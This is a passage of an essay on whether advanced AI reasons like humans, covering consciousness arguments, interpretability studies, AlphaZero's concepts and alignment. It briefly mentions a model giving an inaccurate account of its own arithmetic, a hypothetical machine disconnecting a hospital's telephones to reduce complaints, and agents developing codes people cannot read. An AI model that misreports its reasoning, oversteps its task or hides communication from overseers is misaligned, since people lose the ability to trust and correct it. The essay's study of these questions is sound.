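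In 2018, Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann reanalyzed Sklar and colleagues' data. They found only weak evidence that the hidden sums had any effect, and no good evidence that subtraction differed from addition. Another group had failed to replicate the result, and Moors and Hesselmann judged the evidence for unconscious arithmetic inconclusive. Some later experiments suggest that people can combine the meanings of two unseen numbers. But Handschack, Rothkirch and colleagues (2023), in *No effect of attentional modulation by spatial cueing*, describe the findings as strikingly mixed, even among studies that use only flash suppression.

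So the second premise is at least partly true. People can take in meanings and make simple associations without awareness, but nobody has convincingly shown that they can work through several steps that way. This is evidence that human reasoning depends on access consciousness. It can't show whether experience contributes anything more, because healthy people usually report experiencing the information that is available to them, and no experiment has separated availability from experience.

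### How well people know their own reasoning

The argument from ignorance also depends on the assumption that people have a special insight into human reasoning because they do it themselves. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence that this insight is poor. They asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% chose the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the experimenters suggested it.

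Nisbett and Wilson discussed a 1931 study in which Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach both at once, and asked people to tie them together. The solution was to attach a weight to one cord and set it swinging. When people were stuck, Maier brushed against a cord as he walked past, so that it swung slightly, and many then solved the problem within a minute. Most of them didn't mention the hint. If he also gave them a useless hint, by twirling a weight on a cord, they said that the useless hint had helped.

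In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenters then used a conjuring trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. In the other cases, they gave reasons for a choice they had not made, sometimes citing details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. This is known as choice blindness.

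It affects arguments as well as tastes. In 2016, Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues asked people to solve logic problems and justify their answers, then showed them their own justifications as if somebody else had written them. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected the argument. They were more likely to reject it if their original answer had been wrong, so they judged their own reasoning better when they thought it was someone else's.

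Dehaene and Naccache cite work by Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who found that people can usually report the steps of slow, deliberate thinking accurately. Someone multiplying 17 by 6 can say that they did 10 times 6 first. But they can't say how they knew that 10 times 6 is 60, because the fact just came to mind.

Introspection doesn't give people a complete description of how they reason, so psychologists learned most of what they know about human reasoning by measuring errors, response times and the effects of changing a problem. They could use the same methods on a machine whether or not it had any experiences.

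### The Chinese room

Some philosophers have argued that a computer would lack something essential even if it passed every such test. In John Searle's Chinese room, a man who follows a program for answering questions in Chinese understands none of them. Searle first published the thought experiment in 1980, and he later summarized his argument in a few steps:

1. Programs manipulate symbols only according to their shapes.
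2. Thoughts have meanings, which means that they are about something.
3. Manipulating symbols according to their shapes isn't enough to give them meanings.
4. So running a program isn't enough to have thoughts.

Many critics reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole room, including the rule book, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. The man would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. The critics can answer that two sets of thoughts might exist in one brain without either having access to the other.

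Another reply supposes that the program imitates every nerve cell in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle responded by imagining the man operating a huge system of water pipes, with one valve for each connection in the brain. The pipes go through the same steps as the speaker's brain, but Searle argued that neither they nor the man would understand Chinese. If he is right, a system could follow exactly the human procedure and reach the same conclusions without understanding anything.

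His argument is therefore about understanding, and it gives no reason to expect a machine to reason differently from us. If reasoning requires understanding, we would need another word for what a machine without understanding does, but we could still ask which conclusions it reaches and by what steps.

### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that people can do mathematics no program could do, and the mathematician Roger Penrose developed the idea in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). Unlike Searle's argument, their argument is directly about reasoning. It relies on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that a program can apply. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

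1. Suppose that some program can prove exactly the statements of arithmetic that a human mathematician can prove. Call its formal system F.
2. Gödel showed how to construct a statement G that is true if and only if F can't prove G.
3. If F could prove G, it could also prove that it proves G. That is the same as proving that G is false, so F would be inconsistent.
4. So if F is consistent, it can't prove G, and G is therefore true.
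5. The mathematician can follow these steps and see that G is true.
6. So the mathematician can prove something that F can't, which contradicts the first step.

Lucas concluded that no program can match the human mind. Penrose added that conscious understanding must involve some physical process that no computer can simulate, and he later looked for that process in quantum effects inside brain cells.

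The standard reply, which Putnam gave in 1960, is that the fifth step doesn't follow from the fourth. The fourth step shows only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that conditional statement as well. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Since F contains everything the mathematician can prove, he would have to show that his own mathematical reasoning never leads to a contradiction.

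Mathematicians have been wrong about the soundness of their own reasoning. Frege was confident of the system in *The Basic Laws of Arithmetic* until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 that it contained a contradiction. Penrose replied in 1994 that individual mathematicians make mistakes but can correct them, and that the beliefs they hold after careful checking are clearly sound. The philosopher David Chalmers answered that anyone who is certain of their own soundness, whether human or machine, is led into a contradiction, and he concluded that it is a mistake to be certain of it.

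People also have blind spots like those Gödel found in formal systems. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. Everyone else can see that it is true and say so, but they would not conclude that Lucas's mind works on different principles from theirs.

If the argument succeeded, people would have an ability that no AI on ordinary chips could have, however fast it was. But that alone wouldn't show that the ability came from conscious experience. A brain might unconsciously use some physical process that computers can't imitate.

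### Seth's biological naturalism

The neuroscientist Anil Seth expects consciousness to depend on being alive, a position called biological naturalism. In a 2025 article, *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism*, he warns that people assume intelligence and consciousness go together because they do in humans. On his account, the brain's most basic job is to keep the body alive by predicting and regulating things like heart rate and temperature, and emotions are how this regulation feels. A computer has no living body to maintain. Seth also argues that a simulated brain need not be conscious, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet.

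Seth presents this view, which concerns what machines might feel, as plausible but doesn't claim to have proved it. He accepts that AI could become more intelligent without becoming conscious, so even if he is right, a machine might reason exactly as people do without feeling anything.

Feelings might still influence how people reason. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient he called Elliot, who had lost part of his frontal lobes to a tumor and surgery. Elliot did well on intelligence tests and could list the advantages of different plans, but he showed very little emotion and could spend a whole afternoon deciding how to sort his papers. Damasio concluded that bodily feelings help people narrow their options and stop deliberating.

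If so, a machine without a body would need another way of deciding what matters and when to stop. A chess program does a small part of this by giving each position a score. Nobody knows whether a feeling can do anything that a score can't. Elliot's case doesn't help answer this because his injury took away both the feelings and whatever information they carried.

### Looking for consciousness in AI

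In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues proposed a way to assess AI systems for consciousness without first settling which theory of consciousness is right. They listed 14 properties that a conscious system should have if one or another of several leading theories were true. The properties drawn from workspace theory, for example, include specialized modules, a workspace with limited capacity, and the broadcasting of its contents to all the modules. The more of these properties a system has, the more seriously we should take the possibility that it is conscious. They concluded that no AI system at the time was a strong candidate but that there was no obvious technical barrier to building one.

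This approach assumes that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. If Seth or Tononi is right, a machine could have every indicator without being conscious. But the indicators mostly describe how a system handles information, so checking for them can reveal something about its reasoning even if the assumption is false.

### The J-space

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported something like a workspace inside their own language models. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for patterns of activity that make a model more likely to say a certain word, either immediately or later on. For each layer ℓ they calculated

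J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ]

- h_ℓ is the list of numbers that describes the model's activity at layer ℓ, at one point in a text.
- h_final is the same kind of list at the last layer, from which the model picks its next word.
- ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ is how much a small change at layer ℓ alters the last layer, at the same point in the text or a later one.
- E is the average over many positions in a thousand texts.

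Averaging picks out the patterns that tend to make a word available in general, rather than those that happen to produce it in one text. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the part of a model's activity made up of a small number of these patterns.

Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The pattern for "spider" appeared in the model's middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps changed the answer as expected in 70% of 50 questions that needed an unspoken intermediate step.

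Other tasks hardly depended on the J-space. In one experiment, the researchers swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model read a passage in Spanish. The model then said that the passage was in French, and when asked for a well-known author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The model evidently held information about the language in two forms, only one of which it could use to answer questions. Gurnee and colleagues compare a similar result, about counting the characters in a line, with blindsight.

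They then suppressed the strongest J-space patterns altogether. The model could still classify the mood of a text and answer multiple-choice questions, but with the heaviest suppression it failed nearly all questions that took several steps. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less if it could write out its working, presumably because it could use the written text in place of the workspace.

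According to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the company invited Dehaene and Naccache to comment. They call the discovery a landmark in consciousness research, and they suggested several further tests that psychologists use on people. In one, "violin" at the start of a list of words meant that "river" would come at the end. In preliminary results, suppressing the J-space made the model worse at predicting "river" when many words came in between, but not when the two words were adjacent. This resembles the finding that people need awareness to connect events across a gap. In another experiment, the model received an artificial blend of two country names. The early layers represented the mixture in proportion, while the middle layers switched sharply to one country or the other, somewhat as in ignition.

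Dehaene and Naccache developed the theory that the finding seems to support, so they aren't neutral judges. The comparison with the brain also has limits, because loops of activity keep information in the brain's workspace, while the model's signals only go forward through its layers for each word it writes. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model's many layers might do the same job as loops, and that the model can also read back what it has written. They found no clearly separate specialists of the kind Baars described. The model can also look up anything earlier in the conversation, whereas people quickly forget most of what was on their minds.

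The method finds only ideas that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, and it can't show how those ideas fit together. Pierucci and colleagues describe the J-space as only the part of a model's activity that could influence what it says. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activity at any layer. The rest may be mostly routine processing, but a method that looks for words can't show whether it also includes concepts that have no words.

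None of this shows whether Claude has experiences, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that. When they suppressed part of the J-space, Claude described its own thinking in flatter, more mechanical language. But its descriptions of a person opening a letter from a long-lost friend became flatter in the same way, so the change doesn't show that suppression removed an experience. Dehaene and Naccache expect the puzzle of experience to disappear once scientists fully understand how conscious information is processed, but they recognize that critics could use Claude as evidence against workspace theory by arguing that it has a workspace and obviously feels nothing.

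### Whether ignorance about experience extends to reasoning

Gurnee and colleagues found out how a model got from a web-spinning animal to the number 8 without knowing whether the model experiences anything, which is a counterexample to the third premise. Biologists have known another for decades. Nagel argued in 1974 that nobody can know what it is like to be a bat, but researchers can explain how a bat judges distance. It calls and times the echo. An echo that returns after a hundredth of a second comes from something about 1.7 meters away, since sound travels there and back at roughly 340 meters per second. We therefore know what information the bat uses and that it works out distance from it.

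Supporters of workspace theory believe that consciousness contributes to reasoning only by making information widely available. If they are right, researchers can study that contribution directly, and a machine could make information available in the same way or a different one. Schwitzgebel suggests that an AI might have several partly connected workspaces, so that an idea in one could be used for speech but not for planning. Such a machine could reason in a way that no person does, and we could describe how it reasoned without knowing whether it had one stream of experience, several or none.

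If experience instead makes no difference to what a system does, as integrated information theory allows, then a conscious mind and an unconscious one could go through identical steps. In that case, we don't need to understand experience to explain how anyone reasons.

The argument from ignorance therefore works only if experience does something in reasoning that nothing else can do. Lucas and Penrose tried to find an example, but their argument fails where it requires a mathematician to know that his own reasoning is consistent. Nobody has identified a kind of problem that requires experience. Testing for one would be difficult, because if a machine solved every problem that people can, somebody could reply that it must have become conscious. But if some reasoning did require experience, machines without it should fail in some consistent way, and researchers could look for those failures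 before anyone had explained consciousness.

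## What the workings of present AI systems show

Researchers can record every number inside an AI model while it works and change any of them to see the effect on the answer, which nobody can do with a living brain. This has let them find out how some models reason and which concepts they use. They have also given models the puzzles that psychologists give to people.

### Addition on a clock face

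A very small network uses one of the best-understood procedures in AI. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to add numbers like hours on a clock, starting again from zero after a fixed number of steps. On a 12-hour clock, 7 + 8 = 3, because eight hours after seven o'clock is three o'clock. A person would probably add 7 and 8 to get 15 and then subtract 12.

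The network turned the numbers into rotations instead. On a 12-hour dial, where each hour is a turn of 30 degrees, its procedure would go like this:

1. Turn 7 into an angle of 210 degrees and 8 into an angle of 240 degrees.
2. Store each angle as its cosine and its sine. These are −0.87 and −0.50 for 7, and −0.50 and −0.87 for 8.
3. Use a formula from school trigonometry to find the cosine of the combined angle: (−0.87 × −0.50) − (−0.50 × −0.87) = 0.
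4. Use a similar formula to find its sine: (−0.50 × −0.50) + (−0.87 × −0.87) = 1, apart from rounding. The combined angle is therefore 90 degrees.
5. Score every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the combined angle. The answer 3 is at 90 degrees, so it gets the top score of 1.

The answers 2 and 4 come close, with 0.87 each. A second dial, on which each hour is a turn of 150 degrees, separates them from 3. When the scores from both dials are added, the answer 3 has a total of 2, and no other answer has more than 1. The real network worked with a cycle of 113 instead of 12 and relied on five such dials.

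Nobody had programmed any trigonometry into the network. It trained on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers and at first only memorized them. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it also got nearly all the other pairs right. Nanda and colleagues tested their account of the network by removing parts of it. Without the five dials, it did no better than chance. When they instead removed everything that worked at other frequencies, it did slightly better than the intact network.

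Other networks learn to do the same sums differently. In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues described one that adds 7 and 8 by, in effect, finding the midpoint between them on the dial. All pairs that add up to 3, such as 7 and 8 or 1 and 2, have midpoints on a single line through the center, so the line gives the answer. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews such differences but argues that the solutions share one abstract algorithm. So whether two reasoners use the same procedure can depend on how much detail we describe it in.

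The clock network's procedure is unlike ours, but the sums are ordinary arithmetic. The procedure was much harder to find than to understand, and a student who knows trigonometry can follow every step.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Language models learn arithmetic while learning to predict text. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, adds 36 and 59 without writing out any working. The model follows two paths at the same time. One estimates the sum at roughly 92. The other works out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 and 9 make 15. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

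When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers found a different one inside the model. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such help. People also give false accounts of their own reasoning, so Claude's false account isn't evidence of an alien mind.

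The part of the model that adds 6 and 9 also works outside arithmetic problems. It became active when the model had to complete the date of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 should be from 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the activity pattern for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the model gave 1998 instead. The model had evidently learned a general way to find last digits, not just the answer to one sum.

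On other tasks, the same model reasoned in a more familiar way, and on one medical question it reasoned much as many doctors would. The researchers described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain below the ribs, and asked which other symptom a doctor should check for. The pattern for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, became active, although the word wasn't in the question. The model then suggested asking about vision problems, which preeclampsia can cause. When the researchers suppressed the pattern, the model suggested asking about her appetite instead, which would make sense if she had a gallbladder problem.

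These examples cover very little of what the model does. Anthropic says that even for short prompts its method captures only a fraction of the computation, and that some of what it finds may be an artifact of its tools. Tracing how the model responds to a prompt of a few dozen words takes a person several hours. Familiar procedures are also easier to find than strange ones.

### Human mistakes in language models

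In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues gave language models the kinds of puzzles that people often get wrong. Like the students who judged the arguments about cigarettes, the models were more likely to accept an argument if its conclusion was believable. They also tended to do better on Wason's card puzzle when the rule was about everyday life than when it was arbitrary.

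Other researchers found less resemblance. In 2024 Tiwalayo Eisape and colleagues reported that the larger versions of Google's PaLM 2 were better than people at syllogisms, though they still made some typically human mistakes. S. M. Seals and Valerie Shalin found that changes in the content and format of card puzzles affected language models and people differently. Olivia Macmillan-Scott and Mirco Musolesi found that models' wrong answers to classic reasoning problems often differed from the wrong answers people give.

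The resemblance may also depend on a model's stage of development. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In a 2023 paper, Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues tested a series of OpenAI's models on problems like this. The models made the human mistake more often as they got bigger, but the ChatGPT models mostly avoided it, even when they couldn't write out their working. If a model reasons in a human way only at one stage, its mistakes at that stage don't tell us much about a superintelligence.

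All of these models are now old. The classic puzzles are online with their solutions, so a model may answer correctly from memory. Better models also make fewer mistakes, so psychologists have less to compare.

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, explain why matching behavior is weak evidence of matching mechanisms. In one study they discuss, GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds on tests of understanding false beliefs. In a typical test, Sam sees a closed bag labeled "chocolate" and expects chocolate, but the bag contains popcorn. When Tomer Ullman made small changes to such tests, such as making the bag transparent, the model's performance fell sharply. It could still answer that Sam expected chocolate, although she could see the popcorn. A test designed for children relies on assumptions about how children think, and these may not hold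 for a model.

Belief bias could also have different causes in people and models. People write down true statements more often than obviously false ones, so training a network to predict text could lead it to favor believable conclusions, whether or not they follow from the premises. If belief bias in people comes from a conflict between fast and slow thinking, its cause in models is different. But if Oaksford and Chater are right that everyday human reasoning is about what is probable, the causes may be fairly similar.

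### Predicting what people will choose

A model can also imitate people well because someone trained it to. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur, a language model they had trained further on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. For nearly all the experiments, it predicted new participants' choices better than the specialized models psychologists had built. It also did well when the researchers changed the story around a task, for example by replacing spaceships with magic carpets.

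Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues objected that Centaur can do things no person can, such as recall a string of 256 digits, when most people manage about seven, and produce reaction times of one millisecond. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to choose a particular option. Centaur often still gave the answers people had given to the original task, which suggests that it relied on patterns in the data instead of the instructions.

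Centaur still predicts human choices in the kinds of experiment it was built for, as Binz and colleagues can point out, but a model can predict choices without explaining how people make them. Sailors could predict tides from tables of past tides long before anyone could explain how the Moon causes them.

### Patterns that people can't see

Adversarial examples provide some of the best evidence that machines rely on features people don't notice, although they seem at first to be simple malfunctions. They are pictures altered so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image-recognition network classifies them differently. For example, a network may classify an altered photograph of a dog as a cat.

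In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested another explanation. They took a large set of photographs in ten categories and picked a new category for each one at random. They then changed each photograph's pixels slightly so that a network would put it in the new category, and relabeled it to match. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person, because a picture of a dog might be labeled "cat" or "truck".

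Ilyas and colleagues trained a second network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. It was right 63% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. What people could see in the training pictures had nothing to do with the labels, so the second network must have learned from patterns they couldn't see. Those patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs of cats and trucks, or they wouldn't have helped in the test. So the first network misread the dog because it responded to a real clue that people don't use.

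Some adversarial examples are probably just errors, though. Later in 2019, Preetum Nakkiran created some that fooled a network, but a second network trained on them learned nothing about ordinary photographs.

Differences of this type can depend on training as well as on the kind of machine. Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the outline of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people named one of the two, they chose the outline about 96% of the time, while a standard network chose it 22% of the time. After training on pictures with misleading surfaces, the same type of network chose the outline 81% of the time.

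### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

DeepMind's program AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing only against itself. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that the program's network contains many human chess concepts. Some concepts may be so useful in chess that any strong player will discover them.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They treated a concept as a list of numbers, v, that gives a score to any state of the network. For many positions, they compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with a worse one and looked for a v that satisfied

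v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Here z⁺ is the network's activity during the preferred continuation, z⁻ is its activity during the worse one, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. A suitable v picks out something that the good plan has more of than the bad one. The researchers also looked for versions in which the condition was reversed, because a plan can be good for what it avoids.

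The researchers then filtered the candidate concepts in two steps. First, an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't know a concept had to be able to learn it from examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. Second, the concept had to fit AlphaZero's own games better than games between people, which removed 27.1% of the rest. About 17 in a thousand candidates would pass both filters.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the experiment. Each tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never described the concepts or told the players which puzzles shared a concept.

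The four players found AlphaZero's move in 13 of the 52 puzzles in the first round and in almost half of the puzzles in the last round. One player improved from 0 out of 12 to 5 out of 12, while another went only from 6 correct answers to 7. Performance improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, provoking a Black pawn to advance and attack it, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The resulting position differed only in the pawn's advance, which weakened Black's king. Several moves later, White could give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose the game.

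Chess players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, so this example looks more like a new combination of familiar ideas than a concept beyond human reach. But Schut and colleagues warn that their descriptions may leave something out, because any description has to use words for ideas people already have.

A preprint of *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a concept that one chess player apparently failed to learn. The player found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the training but missed its move in another afterwards. AlphaZero was playing for space and active pieces, whereas people usually want to get their king to safety first. The researchers suspect that rules of thumb like king safety limit which ideas human players consider in a position. If they are right, AlphaZero differs from human players less in its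 concepts than in how much importance it gives them.

The experiment was small, and no comparison group practiced without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The players may only have learned to look for strange moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. The players could learn most of the concepts they saw, but the filtering had already removed any that another learner failed to pick up. Many of the rejected candidates were probably well known or useful only in a single position, but some might have been too hard for anyone to teach.

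### Whether different models arrive at the same concepts

If all capable AI models developed the same concepts, a superintelligence might share most of ours. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as AI models improve, their internal representations converge on a single statistical model of reality, even if one model learns from pictures and another from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

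To test the hypothesis, researchers can give photographs to an image model and the captions to a language model. Each model turns every item into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. In a local comparison, researchers find the ten photographs closest to a given photograph and count how many of their captions are also among the ten closest to its caption. In a global comparison, they consider how similar every item is to every other item.

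Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that bigger models can score higher on such comparisons by chance, partly because they represent each item with longer lists of numbers. If two models produced only random numbers for 1,000 items, a common global measure would give a score of about 0.09 for lists of 100 numbers and 0.5 for lists of 1,000. The local measure would give about 0.01 in both cases.

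The other reason is that bigger models have more layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models allow 144 comparisons, while two 48-layer models allow 2,304, so the larger pair has many more chances of a lucky match.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by repeatedly shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the photographs, then counting only agreement greater than shuffled data would normally produce. When the original score was a best match across layers, they compared it with the best match from each shuffle. After the correction, the global convergence largely disappeared. The models still matched on which items were neighbors, but not on the distances between them. The researchers named this weaker form of convergence the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

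Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction for the best match across layers could itself have removed the signs of global convergence, so they consider the question open.

Even complete convergence between models wouldn't show that they share our concepts. As Pierucci and colleagues point out, two models could converge on a distinction that people don't make. If they did converge on human concepts, their training data might be the reason. People choose what to photograph and write the captions, so a model trained on photographs or captions learns from data that already reflects human categories.

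### Counting concepts that nobody has

Pierucci and colleagues believe that language models may contain xeno-representations, distinctions that people have no adequate concept for. They begin by comparing the number of possible distinctions with the number of possible descriptions.

A network with ten units, each either on or off, has 2^10 = 1,024 possible states. A property of the network, such as "the third unit is on", divides these states into those that have it and those that don't, so there are 2^1024 possible properties, or about 1.8 × 10^308. An alphabet of 30 characters allows only about 5 × 10^147 descriptions of 100 characters, so nearly all of these properties have no description that short.

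If we treat the number of states as infinite, some properties have no finite description. We could number all the finite descriptions and match each one with a different state. We could then define a new property that applies to each of these states exactly when the matching description doesn't. The new property differs from every description at the matching state, so no description fits it.

The mathematics is correct, but it applies to almost everything. A pocket calculator with 40 on-or-off memory cells has about a trillion possible states and about 2 to the power of a trillion properties, yet nobody thinks calculators have concepts beyond human understanding. Almost all of these properties are arbitrary sets of states that make no difference to what the calculator does. The same count applies to the brain, but it doesn't show that people have thoughts they can't describe.

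Pierucci and colleagues accept that counting alone can't show that any model contains a xeno-representation. By their definition, a representation must track some regularity and affect what the model does. They regard it as an empirical question whether trained models contain representations that people can't interpret. They also note that mathematical results about what networks can compute don't require the useful distinctions to make sense to people. This is true, but it too shows only that such representations are possible.

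### Locating a representation without understanding it

To look for xeno-representations, Pierucci and colleagues separate finding a representation from interpreting it. Their hypothetical example is a pattern in a model that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive ending in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a law, and a late step that changes the result of a computer program. Researchers could record when the pattern is active, strengthen or suppress it, and predict the effects without knowing what it represents. We might say it represents an expectation that turns out to be wrong, but the model might group the cases by something more precise.

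A candidate would have to meet three conditions:

- Researchers can find the same pattern repeatedly in different contexts.
- Changing it has a specific effect on what the model does, and changing a random pattern by the same amount doesn't.
- Attempts to interpret it give weak or inconsistent results, even though the pattern itself is stable.

They also recommend finding candidates in one set of data and testing them in another, because a search through thousands of patterns will turn up some striking coincidences.

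The third condition is a problem, because people may fail to interpret something only for want of the right idea. This happened with networks that do multiplication in which numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock. Researchers used the method that had worked for addition and found a jumble of all frequencies, which suggested that the procedure was harder to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analyzes such a network with a mathematical tool suited to multiplication and finds a simple procedure that turns multiplication into addition, much as people did for centuries with tables of logarithms.

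On a 7-hour clock, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. The second power is 2, because 3 × 3 = 9 and nine hours take the clock to 2. The third power is 6. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add their exponents, 2 + 3 = 5, and look up the fifth power of 3, which is 5. Multiplying directly gives the same answer, since 2 × 6 = 12 and twelve hours take the clock to 5.

This procedure could have looked like a good candidate for something alien until somebody tried the right tool. The proposed tests can therefore identify patterns that nobody understands yet, but they can't show that nobody ever will. The definition of a xeno-representation requires that people lack an adequate concept for it, not that they be unable to form one.

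Pierucci and colleagues say that all their examples of xeno-representations are hypothetical. They think systems with senses unlike ours may be among the best places to look for real ones. An electronic nose, for instance, identifies smells from the way many gas sensors react over time. A network that learns from these signals might make useful distinctions that no person has needed to name.

### From present systems to a superintelligence

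None of these systems is a superintelligence. AlphaZero is superhuman only at a few board games, and the most detailed findings about language models concern small tasks in models that companies have since replaced. Findings about these systems could be a poor guide to much more capable ones.

Newer systems have solved harder problems than any of these. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. According to Pierucci and colleagues, about ten thousand AI agents worked on it and exchanged millions of messages. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the solution, called the problem "apparently settled" but hasn't finished its evaluation. OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a program that checks every step against fixed rules of logic. People wrote those rules, so the result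 doesn't depend on an alien logic, though the agents may have found it by strange procedures that the Lean proof doesn't record.

Agents trained to cooperate benefit from messages that are short and useful to each other, whether or not people can read them. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which agents developed codes that worked almost perfectly but that people could hardly interpret. In another experiment, agents started with human language but drifted away from normal usage when training rewarded only success at the task. Communication can also change an agent's concepts. When a code distinguished objects by certain features, the agents came to represent those features more strongly, and their representations became more alike.

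These experiments used much simpler agents than those that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, so the effect might be weaker in large models that start with a thorough knowledge of human language. The agents' language drifted less when the researchers also rewarded them for keeping to human grammar and meaning, which suggests that developers will have some control over how human their systems' concepts remain.

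## What the answer changes for alignment

How human an AI system's concepts remain matters most to the people who instruct and supervise it. Pachocki divides alignment, the effort to make such a system act as people intend, into two parts. Goal alignment means the system tries to accomplish the goal people set for it. Value alignment means it holds general principles and acts reasonably on them, even when its instructions are unclear or conflict. The machine that disconnected a hospital's telephone to reduce complaints was pursuing its stated goal, but it lacked the principles that would have ruled out that method.

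### Different laws and different goals

If a machine reasoned by different laws of logic, people couldn't rely on their interpretation of anything it said. Suppose the machine runs a power station and tells the operator, "If the pressure goes above 10 bar, I will open the valve." When the pressure reaches 12 bar, the operator uses modus ponens to infer that the valve will open. If the machine rejected modus ponens, the operator couldn't rely on that inference. If it thought a statement could be both true and false, its report that the valve wasn't open wouldn't rule out that the valve was open. Asking for an explanation wouldn't help much, because the operator would have to interpret that too.

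No known AI system reasons by a logic fundamentally different from ours, and people could cope with one whose logic differed only slightly. Engineers who knew its rules might be able to translate its statements, as Gödel and Gentzen translated classical logic into intuitionistic logic.

Different goals are a danger even if the machine reasons exactly as we do. If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, a machine could know what its makers want and still work towards something else.

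Auditors can catch human embezzlers partly because they can guess how an embezzler thinks. Investigators would have the same advantage over a machine with foreign goals if it reasoned in familiar ways, but they would lose it if the machine's reasoning were foreign too.

### Checking a result without following the steps

Even if nobody could follow a machine's procedures, people could still check many of its results. For example, someone who looks for factors of 8,051 by dividing it by each prime number in turn, starting with 2, needs 23 divisions to find 83 × 97, but checking that answer takes only one multiplication.

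Factoring a number takes more work than checking the factors, and the gap grows quickly with the size of the number. In 2020, Fabrice Boudot and colleagues factored a 250-digit number, which took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on a single processor core. A computer can check the result in a fraction of a second by multiplying the two factors. The check is the same whether the factors came from a standard method, a lucky guess or a procedure that no person could follow.

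We can't check every claim a machine makes just by examining its answer. If it proposes a route through 50 cities, we can add up the distances to check that the route is shorter than 5,000 kilometers, but we can't confirm that no shorter route exists just by looking at it.

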